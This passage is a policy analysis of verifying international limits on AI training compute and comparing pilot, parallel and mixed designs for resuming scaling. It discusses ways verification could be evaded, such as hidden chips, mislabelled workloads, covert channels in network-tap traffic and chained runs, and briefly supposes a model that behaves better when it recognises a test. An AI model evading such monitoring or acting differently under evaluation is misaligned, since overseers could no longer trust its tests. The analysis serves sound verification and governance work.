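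The nearest parallel to telling 3C from 4C is the inspection of Iran's uranium enrichment. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67%, though its centrifuges could go much higher. When Iran passed the limit in July 2019, inspectors confirmed it within days, though Iran had announced it. So inspectors with good access and instruments can measure a difference of degree, but the inspectors in Iran could not stop it from later enriching to 60%.

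This history suggests that the 1946 report was too pessimistic about inspecting declared plants, but that its concern about hidden ones was justified. The history is a weaker guide to AI. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect with a swab, whereas a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb barely changes from year to year, while the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. But one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations brief, so inspectors can start by counting the chips made there.

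A pilot run also differs from the authority proposed in 1946, because the five developers keep their data centres. With 300,000 chips, the larger American company could complete a lawful run at C in 33 days, and if it carried on, it would reach 3C on day 100. Inspectors therefore can't treat the existence of its data centre as a warning. They still have to watch how the company uses the chips, which is close to the kind of inspection that Acheson and Lilienthal's group thought inadequate. To get the full benefit of the group's bright line, a treaty would have to take the large clusters away from everyone except the pilot project.

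### Counting chips and watching what they do

For a declared run, inspectors need to know how many chips it used, for how long, and whether the finished model came from that run alone. They would start with a register of every chip, its owner and its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments let inspectors into data centres. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. A more advanced option is for chips to prove their location remotely.

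A register has to track chips from the factory, because many are not yet in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The other four million were presumably in transit or awaiting installation. That is enough for more than thirteen companies the size of the larger American one in the example.

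The register also needs a minimum cluster size. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues would ban any concentration of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The draft would require approval for training runs from 10²² FLOP and ban them from 10²⁴. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at half capacity, 16 chips would need about two weeks to reach the first threshold and about four years to reach the second. An unmonitored cluster of that size could therefore easily evade the approval rule, but not the training ban.

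An inspector who has counted the chips still doesn't know what they are doing. The United Nations brief describes power meters that detect tampering and monitors that measure how much data passes between chips, both of which operators could add to existing data centres. These would help to reveal a large training run, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but they cannot show what the chips are computing. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, but hope that tamper-resistant features in the chips would later permit fewer inspections.

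Network taps would provide more detail. A tap copies the data passing through a cable and sends it to a separate group of computers that check it against the rules. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests letting the developer see every bit that goes to the inspector, so that the developer can confirm the tap is doing only what both sides agreed to. A dishonest developer might still hide messages in the timing of data packets or in fields that nobody can verify. An active tap could disrupt these hidden channels by altering the traffic as it passes.

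Taps become much more useful with recomputation. The developer declares what each group of chips did, and inspectors pick some of that work at random, repeat it on computers they trust, and compare the results with the recorded traffic. If the developer had declared that chips were serving customers when they were training a model, the results would not match. Because the selection is random, inspectors need to repeat only a small part of the work.

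The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot of such a system, which connects network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The paper also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks the monitoring equipment on H100 servers and publishes the results even when the equipment fails. Attacking the equipment is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but Amodo's pilot covers only one rack, which holds a few dozen chips, and the larger American company has 300,000.

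*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how the parts might fit together. Operators could in principle add the system to existing data centres using off-the-shelf components, and confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Guards and inspectors would have to make sure nobody rewired anything. *If you can't trust then verify*, which introduces Cankaya's wider proposal to general readers, says many pieces still need extensive work.

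A tool that measured only the size of each run would leave a large loophole. A developer could train a model to 3C, save the weights, and months later continue from them in what it declared as a separate run of C. Each run would be lawful, but the result would be a 4C model. Inspectors would need a record of which weights each run started from. They would also have to decide whether to count the compute other models used to generate a run's training data. The LessWrong version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, likewise expects that checking total training FLOP will not be enough.

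### Workload records and a 6% error

Companies already keep records of what their chips do, and auditors could check these before any new hardware is ready. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that a company log every job, along with the chips it used, who started it, when it ran, and the model or data involved. Human and AI reviewers would sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them.

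Dean and Larsen want to limit the share of a company's compute that goes into improving AI, not the size of any one run. They judge that a determined company could cheat their basic method, for instance by using undeclared chips or mislabelling capability research. They think that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even when companies are under strong pressure to cheat. When they announced the proposal a day later, they wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

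Dean and Larsen's 6% error applies to a whole company's computation. If it applied to each run, auditors could tell 3C from 4C. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, which could perform about 62C of computation in a year at the speeds used in the earlier examples. If auditors lost track of 6% of that, they could miss 3.7C, more than an entire 3C run. The larger American company in the example has far fewer chips, and 6% of its yearly total is only 0.66C.

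Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem at large plants. A plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, measured to within 1%, could lose 80 kilograms without anyone being sure, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb. So the IAEA also uses seals, cameras and resident inspectors. AI auditors would also need to combine methods. A 3C run hidden within 6% of OpenAI's compute would need about 100,000 chips working together for almost 300 days, and network monitors should have a good chance of noticing that.

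Random sampling would also help. Dean and Larsen suggest that each report describe perhaps 30 projects from the supposedly harmless category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a disguised training run took up 10% of that compute, the chance of picking it at least once in 30 draws would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If it took up only 2%, the chance would be 45% for one report but almost 99% over the seven reports that a 100-day run would span. The run could still go unrecognised after being picked, because the company would presumably have prepared a false description.

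### What the finished model reveals

Testing the finished model is a poor way to check how much compute went into it, because better methods can raise its scores as much as extra compute can. If a company's model scored surprisingly well, inspectors couldn't tell from the scores whether the company had cheated or found a better method, but they would have good reason to examine its records more closely.

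Tests do matter for the gate decision, but each side has something to keep secret. A Chinese company will not want American evaluators to copy its weights, and the evaluators won't want the company to see their questions in advance. The United Nations brief describes a partial solution called confidential computing, which is already available in the newest chips. The two sides agree on a program, run it on the private model and the private test, and learn only the final result. According to the brief, this is probably not secure against everything a state could do. A neutral data centre that both sides built and guarded together would offer better protection.

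### Whether the tools would be ready

Estimates of when these tools will be ready differ widely, partly because they concern different tools. *Introducing Plan A* puts the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, concludes that states could verify limits on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose monitoring hardware and set up a jointly verified data centre for confidential checks. Harack, the corresponding author, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, so it would be better to leave such rules out of a treaty on training.

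Experts disagree most about hardware that could satisfy rival states. The most optimistic experts in the United Nations brief think it could reach large-scale production in two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic think it is impossible. Inspectors could begin counting chips and auditing records almost at once, while taps and recomputation are in trials.

If engineers started work only when a six-month halt like Plan A's began, most of the better tools would not be ready in time. Verifying the first step after the halt would then depend on chip counts, human inspectors and company records, which are more reliable for finding a run three times too large than one a third too large. The bright line is therefore most valuable at the first step.

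### How long a hidden 1.5% would need

The most specific estimate relevant to detecting covert runs comes from the AI Futures Project, which thinks searchers could locate 98.5% of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and that searchers could trace the rest through chip companies' customer records. Scher and colleagues would also use mandatory reports, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers.

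How much could a government do with the other 1.5%? With C at 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as before, 3C is 1.3 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents is for the end of 2025, and its *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China.

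The table shows how long the hidden chips would take to complete one 3C run at half capacity. The first duration assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as in the earlier examples. The second uses the H100's rated speed for less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1.979 × 10¹⁵. The power figures assume that hidden chips use as much electricity per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's did in 2025, when 1.9 gigawatts powered the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s.

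| Whose chips | Hidden 1.5% | Days for a 3C run | Days with 8-bit arithmetic | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world's | 780,000 | 38 | 19 | 870 megawatts |
| The United States' | 560,000 | 53 | 27 | 630 megawatts |
| China's | 78,000 | 385 | 194 | 87 megawatts |

The first row is unrealistic because no single party would control every hidden chip. China could match a 3C run in roughly six to thirteen months, and the United States in one or two months. But an American project would need about the output of a medium-sized power station, which would be much harder to hide than China's 87 megawatts. A two-country treaty would also have to cover the remaining 18% of the world's compute, since either side could use chips in a third country.

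These times assume the chips work together in one place. If the owner scattered them to avoid detection, the 385 days would become about 650 to 890, based on the slowdown of 1.7 to 2.3 times that Belfield cites for runs split among distant sites. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. It also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers working together, which nobody could organise in secret.

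*Introducing Plan A* seems far more reassuring, because it estimates that the hidden 1.5% would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive advantage. But that estimate covers a different task. A 3C run is a single large job, whereas automating AI research would probably take many experiments and several generations of models. The time needed for a 3C run also depends heavily on C. If the halt froze developers at ten times the assumed level and the chip stock stayed the same, China's hidden chips would need more than ten years for a 3C run, but they could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours.

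The danger from hidden chips should shrink as scaling continues, as long as auditors at the chip factories keep new chips from going missing, as in Plan A. If the licensed stock doubled every year, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to less than 0.1% in four years. The hidden chips would be no slower, but each new compute level would be harder for them to reach. A cheat is therefore most likely to match the first step after a halt.

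At that first step, a government would gain more by cheating under a pilot than under a parallel step. During a pilot, the other developers are limited to C, so a government that secretly trained a 3C model would have the only 3C model that supervisors haven't locked away. After a parallel step, a covert 3C run gains little, because anyone with enough chips may train at that scale openly. To get ahead, the government would have to train above 3C. A 10C run on China's hidden chips would take about three and a half years at the first speed in the table.

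The length of the followers' wait, 220 days in the example, therefore matters. China's covert run takes 385 days at the slower speed, so if it started at the same time as the pilot, Chinese companies could lawfully start their own 3C runs long before it finished. At the faster speed it takes 194 days and would finish shortly before the wait ended. The bright line does not help inspectors find a covert run, and it adds little once they have found one, because a large undeclared run would be illegal under both designs. It would help mainly when the evidence was vague, for instance if a whistleblower reported a large run at a licensed company without knowing its size.

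Governments would not rely entirely on the treaty's inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested what satellites can reveal at a data centre in the United Arab Emirates and at xAI's site in Memphis, and found that companies' announcements did not always match what was happening on the ground. A satellite can show a new building, but not what the computers inside it are doing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring compute abroad. IFP also wants the United States to use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures together.

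A developer could cheat by renting chips as well as by hiding them. The United Nations brief warns that a developer might use data centres in countries that don't enforce the rules. It describes a system in which developers must report a large run in advance and data-centre companies must confirm the report before supplying the chips. In a pilot, those companies would only have to refuse every request for a run above C. In a parallel step, each company would see only the part of a run that it hosted, so someone would have to add up the parts to check whether a developer had exceeded 3C.

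### Evaluators inside the companies

The nearest existing practice to on-site inspection began in autumn 2026. Anthropic's October post *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

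OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four groups: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a frontier company without stopping its work, but they are still far from treaty inspection. Both companies are American and agreed voluntarily. METR has only an agreement with the company it is examining, not the legal authority that a bank examiner has. The evaluators also mainly assess risk, and nobody has asked them to certify the FLOP in a training run to a suspicious foreign government.

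The limits on publication would need to change too. Redactions as heavy as those in METR's assessment of Anthropic may be reasonable in a public report, but if the states have 30 days to decide whether followers may train, they need to see the evidence, and the operator must not be able to delay it. Under a treaty, a small group of officials from each member state could receive the full report, and the public could receive a shorter one. Any of these officials might leak the full report, which would worry the operator of a pilot more than it would worry a company in a parallel step whose rivals were already training at the same level.

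### When five models need evaluation at once

Few people can do this work. METR appears on both companies' lists, so two developers already depend partly on the same organisation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proper evaluation of a 3C model takes 30 specialists 90 days, and that Washington and Beijing can agree on only 60 whom they both trust. With one pilot model, those 60 could form two independent teams and check each other's findings.

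If five developers finished together, the same 60 specialists could examine two models at a time. The first two reports would arrive after 90 days, the next two after 180 and the last after 270. Dividing the specialists equally among the five models would avoid a queue, but no report would be ready for 225 days. Either way, the specialists would be under pressure to be less thorough, and every government would have a company waiting for their answer.

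In the five-developer example, unequal chip counts largely prevent a queue for evaluation. The two American companies finish on days 100 and 150, so their evaluations overlap for 40 days, and the other three models arrive one at a time. The queue would be longest if all five developers had the same number of chips, so a parallel step that gave each an equal chance of finishing first would strain evaluators the most.

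A queue can also form before training starts. If each developer must pass its own safety checks, all five will want approval on the day the ceiling rises. A pilot only delays this rush to day 220, when its followers will all apply, though evaluators would by then have tests they had already tried on a 3C model. If the specialists can review only two applications at a time, the states must still decide who goes first, even though they agreed to a parallel step. A company that waits two rounds for approval starts months behind its rivals.

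## Designs between one run and all at once

States have options between one run and five at once. They could allow two pilots, move a single pilot from country to country, admit followers a few at a time, or use different rules at different compute levels. Each option gives up part of the safety of a single pilot or part of the equality of a parallel step.

### Two pilots, one in each bloc

The United States and China could each operate a pilot at 3C and send inspectors to the other's site, while all other developers stay at C until both governments have cleared both models. This has a political advantage over a single pilot on American soil, which could look like the start of a deal that leaves China permanently in second place. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept such a deal. The inspections could work as in Plan A, for which Rodriguez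 and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars.

Unequal chip counts would make the pilots finish at different times. In the example, the larger American company needs 100 days for a 3C run and the larger Chinese company needs 400. China could pool its two companies' chips, for a total of 125,000, and the treaty could limit the American pilot to the same number. Each run would then take 240 days. Evaluation and voting would add 120 days, so followers would start on day 360 instead of day 220.

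Two pilots also mean two untested models. With the probabilities assumed earlier, and counting the pilots among the five runs, the expected number of failed runs is 0.15, slightly more than the 0.14 for one pilot and half the 0.30 for a parallel step. But this assumes that the two teams of evaluators make independent mistakes. If both teams always made the same mistakes, the figure would be 0.18.

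Each government would be tempted to judge its own model kindly and its rival's harshly. The treaty could close the level to both if either pilot failed badly, so that each side would want the other's run to go well. But a government whose own pilot was in trouble would then lose nothing by finding fault with the other. Two national pilots also lack an advantage that Belfield sees in a joint project. Rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack from a joint project, because no leader could easily talk every partner into one in secret.

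### Bengio's network of laboratories

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2023) proposes spreading the work more widely, across a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, mostly publicly funded but independent of any government. An umbrella organisation would set their safety standards and might pool their computing power. The laboratories would share progress with each other but keep much of it from the public. They would work only on developing safe AIs that could defend humanity against rogue ones, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

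Bengio wants several laboratories so that no single failure is fatal. If one of them lost control of an AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AIs of comparable power. A single pilot model has no such backup, since every other model is at least one level below it. But the backup is only reliable against a flaw confined to one laboratory. Laboratories that share their methods will also share some of their mistakes, and if a shared flaw made one AI go rogue, the AIs meant to stop it might go rogue too.

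The essay is about defence rather than resuming scaling, so it sets no compute levels or order of training. If all the laboratories trained at 3C at the same time, the network would be a parallel step among public bodies, with less commercial pressure. It would include China only through common safety standards and some shared methods. A later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), calls for managing transformative AI as a global public good, which is hard to reconcile with a network open only to democracies.

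### Taking turns as host

A rotating pilot still has only one run at each level, but a different country hosts each run. The United States might host the run at 3C, China at 9C and Singapore at 27C. Forethought's plan to spread data centres across member states has a similar aim, though its sites would all operate at once.

A host that expects to be a guest at the next level has some reason to behave well, but the states might never open that level. If each level has a one-in-four chance of being the last, the second host has a 75% chance of getting its turn and the third has 56%. The turns are also unequal, because a 27C model would probably be far more powerful than a 3C model. Each host is therefore more tempted than the last to keep the model, and has fewer future turns to lose. Drawing lots for the host after each vote to open a level would at least stop governments from voting with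 their own turn in mind.

Rotating the host is also expensive, because each new host would need a computing cluster, which Belfield estimates costs around ten times as much as a training run on it. CERN, the European physics laboratory that Belfield takes as a model of gradual investment, built its accelerators one after another but kept them near Geneva. The states could instead keep one site and rotate the operator and the chief supervisor. This would save money but leave the same government in control of the territory.

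### Small groups and staggered release

After a successful pilot, the states could admit followers in small groups. A flaw the pilot's evaluators missed might then be discovered before it reached every developer. If one of the five runs is the pilot and the other four follow in two pairs, the expected number of failed runs falls from 0.14 to 0.12, provided each evaluation is independent of the last.

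The gain is small, and the last group waits a long time. If the two American companies start on day 220, the slower one finishes on day 370, and the Chinese companies can't start until day 490, after another 120 days of evaluation and voting. Starting with the larger company from each country is fairer but slower, because the Chinese one finishes on day 620 and the second group can't start until day 740.

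Under staggered release, all developers train at once but models reach the public one at a time. Belfield describes a release gate that would suit this design. A regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a company may deploy its model, and can order more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Watching one model in use for some months could reveal kinds of misuse that laboratory tests had missed.

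This would change very little in the example. Suppose each model takes 90 days to evaluate and must then be on the market for 90 days before the next one is released. The larger American company releases its model on day 190. The smaller company's model is ready on day 240 but has to wait until day 280. None of the other three companies has finished training by then, so the rule delays only one company, by 40 days.

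Meanwhile, all five have been training at 3C from the start, which carries all the dangers a model poses before its release. Staggered release is a reasonable addition to a parallel step, but it does not replace a pilot.

### Parallel steps first, a single pilot later

States could also switch designs at a stated compute level. Developers would move up together below that level, while models were relatively weak, and above it a pilot would have to go first. Published plans already contain parts of this design. Those by Miotti and by Hausenloy and colleagues would reserve training above a threshold for one consortium. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, compares eight proposals, four of which give compute thresholds. All four would ban training runs above some level between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Three also set a lower level, either 10²² or 10²⁵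 FLOP, above which runs would need a licence or monitoring.

In each of those three proposals, the upper level is 100 times the lower one, which leaves room for four threefold steps. A treaty could let developers take steps in parallel within that band and allow only a pilot above it. In the five-developer example, though, the pilot would have to begin immediately, because a run at 3C exceeds even the highest limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 2.3C.

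A fixed switching level would also go out of date. Suppose the states set it at 9C and training becomes 1.9 times as efficient each year. After two years, a run at 2.5C would produce a model as capable as a 9C run would have at the start. To keep requiring a pilot for that capability, the states would have to lower the switching level to 2.5C, but by then all five developers might already be training at 3C.

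Exempting a consortium from a limit is also hard to justify on safety grounds alone. If a run above the limit could be catastrophic, it is not clear why anyone should do it, and if it is safe, the five developers will ask why they can't do one too. The best justification is that the consortium's site might contain failures better than ordinary data centres, but the states would need good evidence that it would.

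This order gives states time to build such a site and recruit its staff during the parallel steps. It helps inspectors less, because they most need a pilot's clear rule at the first step after a halt.

### A few secure sites and many off switches

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would centralise training but share the power to stop it. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few secure sites and supervise all AI research above a threshold that would fall as methods improved. It would at first be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which in the 1950s put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority.

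If enough member states agreed (30%, for example), they could shut down the computing sites remotely. The sites would also be far from cities, so that in an extreme case a state could destroy them with missiles while killing few people.

The 30% rule is a promising compromise between a veto for every member and a majority vote. Suppose ten members judge independently, each with a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run and a 10% chance of mistaking a safe run for a dangerous one. The results are as follows.

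| Votes needed to stop a run | Chance of stopping a dangerous run | Chance of stopping a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 99.9% | 65% |
| 3 of 10 | 95% | 7% |
| 6 of 10 | 38% | 0.01% |

However, allies will not judge independently, and any bloc with three votes could stop every run it disliked. The missiles are a more serious problem, because a threatened host might move its chips somewhere harder to hit, and an attack could start a war.

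The proposal also includes no later stage for other developers to follow. States would gradually regain control of computing power, under quotas that could reflect population and need, but they would use it to run the organisation's models. A pilot-run treaty could use the voting rule for stopping a run without the monopoly.

### Four events in the five-developer example

The next table compares a single pilot, two pilots and a parallel step. The single pilot is an extra project in the United States that finishes training on day 100. The two pilots have 125,000 chips each and finish on day 240. In the last row, the American government seizes the first model on its territory as training ends, and the Chinese government responds by pooling all Chinese chips.

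| Event | Single pilot | Two pilots | Parallel step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models pass every test | All five developers get copies or start their own runs on day 220 | Other developers start on day 360 | Developers finish their own models between day 100 and day 1,000 |
| The results are ambiguous | One model stays locked away and the five developers wait at C | Two models stay locked away and the other developers wait at C | Training continues unless governments stop it |
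| Evaluators find a danger after 90 days | One model above C exists | Two models above C exist, in rival states | Three models above C exist, one of them half-trained |
| The host state breaks the agreement | The United States leads China by 240 days | Neither side leads | The United States leads China by 180 days |

The designs differ most when the results are ambiguous. Suppose evaluators find that a model behaves better when it recognises a test, and they cannot tell why. With one or two pilots, the other developers would have to keep waiting while that question was open. In a parallel step, they would already be scaling and would carry on unless someone persuaded Washington and Beijing to stop their own companies.

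Such results are likely to be common. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines which conditions should allow a compute limit to rise. A good condition would reflect the true level of risk and leave no doubt about whether developers had met it, but these aims usually conflict. Finke ranks accuracy first and verifiability below national sovereignty. A treaty with those priorities would often produce evidence that states could dispute, so it should set out in advance what happens during a dispute.

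A second pilot could help settle the dispute. If two models trained by different methods both behave better when they are being tested, the cause is probably shared. If only one does, the cause is probably specific to that model. But the government with the worse model would have an incentive to call the flaw shared, so that its rival would have to wait too.

The number of models that exist when evaluators find a danger differs less between the designs than one might expect. In the parallel step, evaluators report on the first American model on day 190. By then, the smaller American company has finished its run and the larger Chinese company has reached 1.4C. The other two developers are still below C.

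With two pilots, each government would have to lock away its own model if its rival's had a fault, unless it could show that its own did not share the fault. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Two pilots would need both in place before training began, since neither government is likely to accept a warning sign that its rival proposes after seeing the results.

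Two pilots work best if the host breaks the agreement. If Washington seized a single pilot, China would need 240 days to train an equal model with its pooled chips. In a parallel step, the larger Chinese company would already be a quarter of the way through its run, and the pooled chips could finish it in another 180 days. With two pilots, China's model would be ready on the same day as the American one. Washington could gain a lead by breaking the agreement early and putting all 500,000 American chips on its run, but even if it did so on the first day, the lead would be only 180 days. The disadvantage is that both governments would then have a 3C model and no agreement to restrain them.

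A host might not have to break the agreement to keep the pilot's model. Finke would let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. If the United States gave notice on day 100, it could lawfully leave on about day 220 with the single pilot's model still on its territory. The treaty would need to require a host to give up or destroy the weights before leaving.

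### Secrets and hidden chips

None of these arrangements removes the disclosure dilemma, in which the details that help followers repeat a safe run also help them build more capable models. Two pilots may make it worse, because each side's evaluators would need to know how the other side trained its model before they could tell whether a flaw is shared. The American and Chinese governments would both be reluctant to reveal that.

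Inspectors would also have to search for covert runs just as thoroughly, and some mixed designs would give a covert run more time. By the earlier estimate, China's hidden chips would need 194 to 385 days for a 3C run. Followers wait 220 days under a single pilot, 360 days under two pilots, and up to 740 days if they are in the second of two groups. China would have little reason to cheat at 3C while it had its own pilot, but much more if both of its companies were in the second group.
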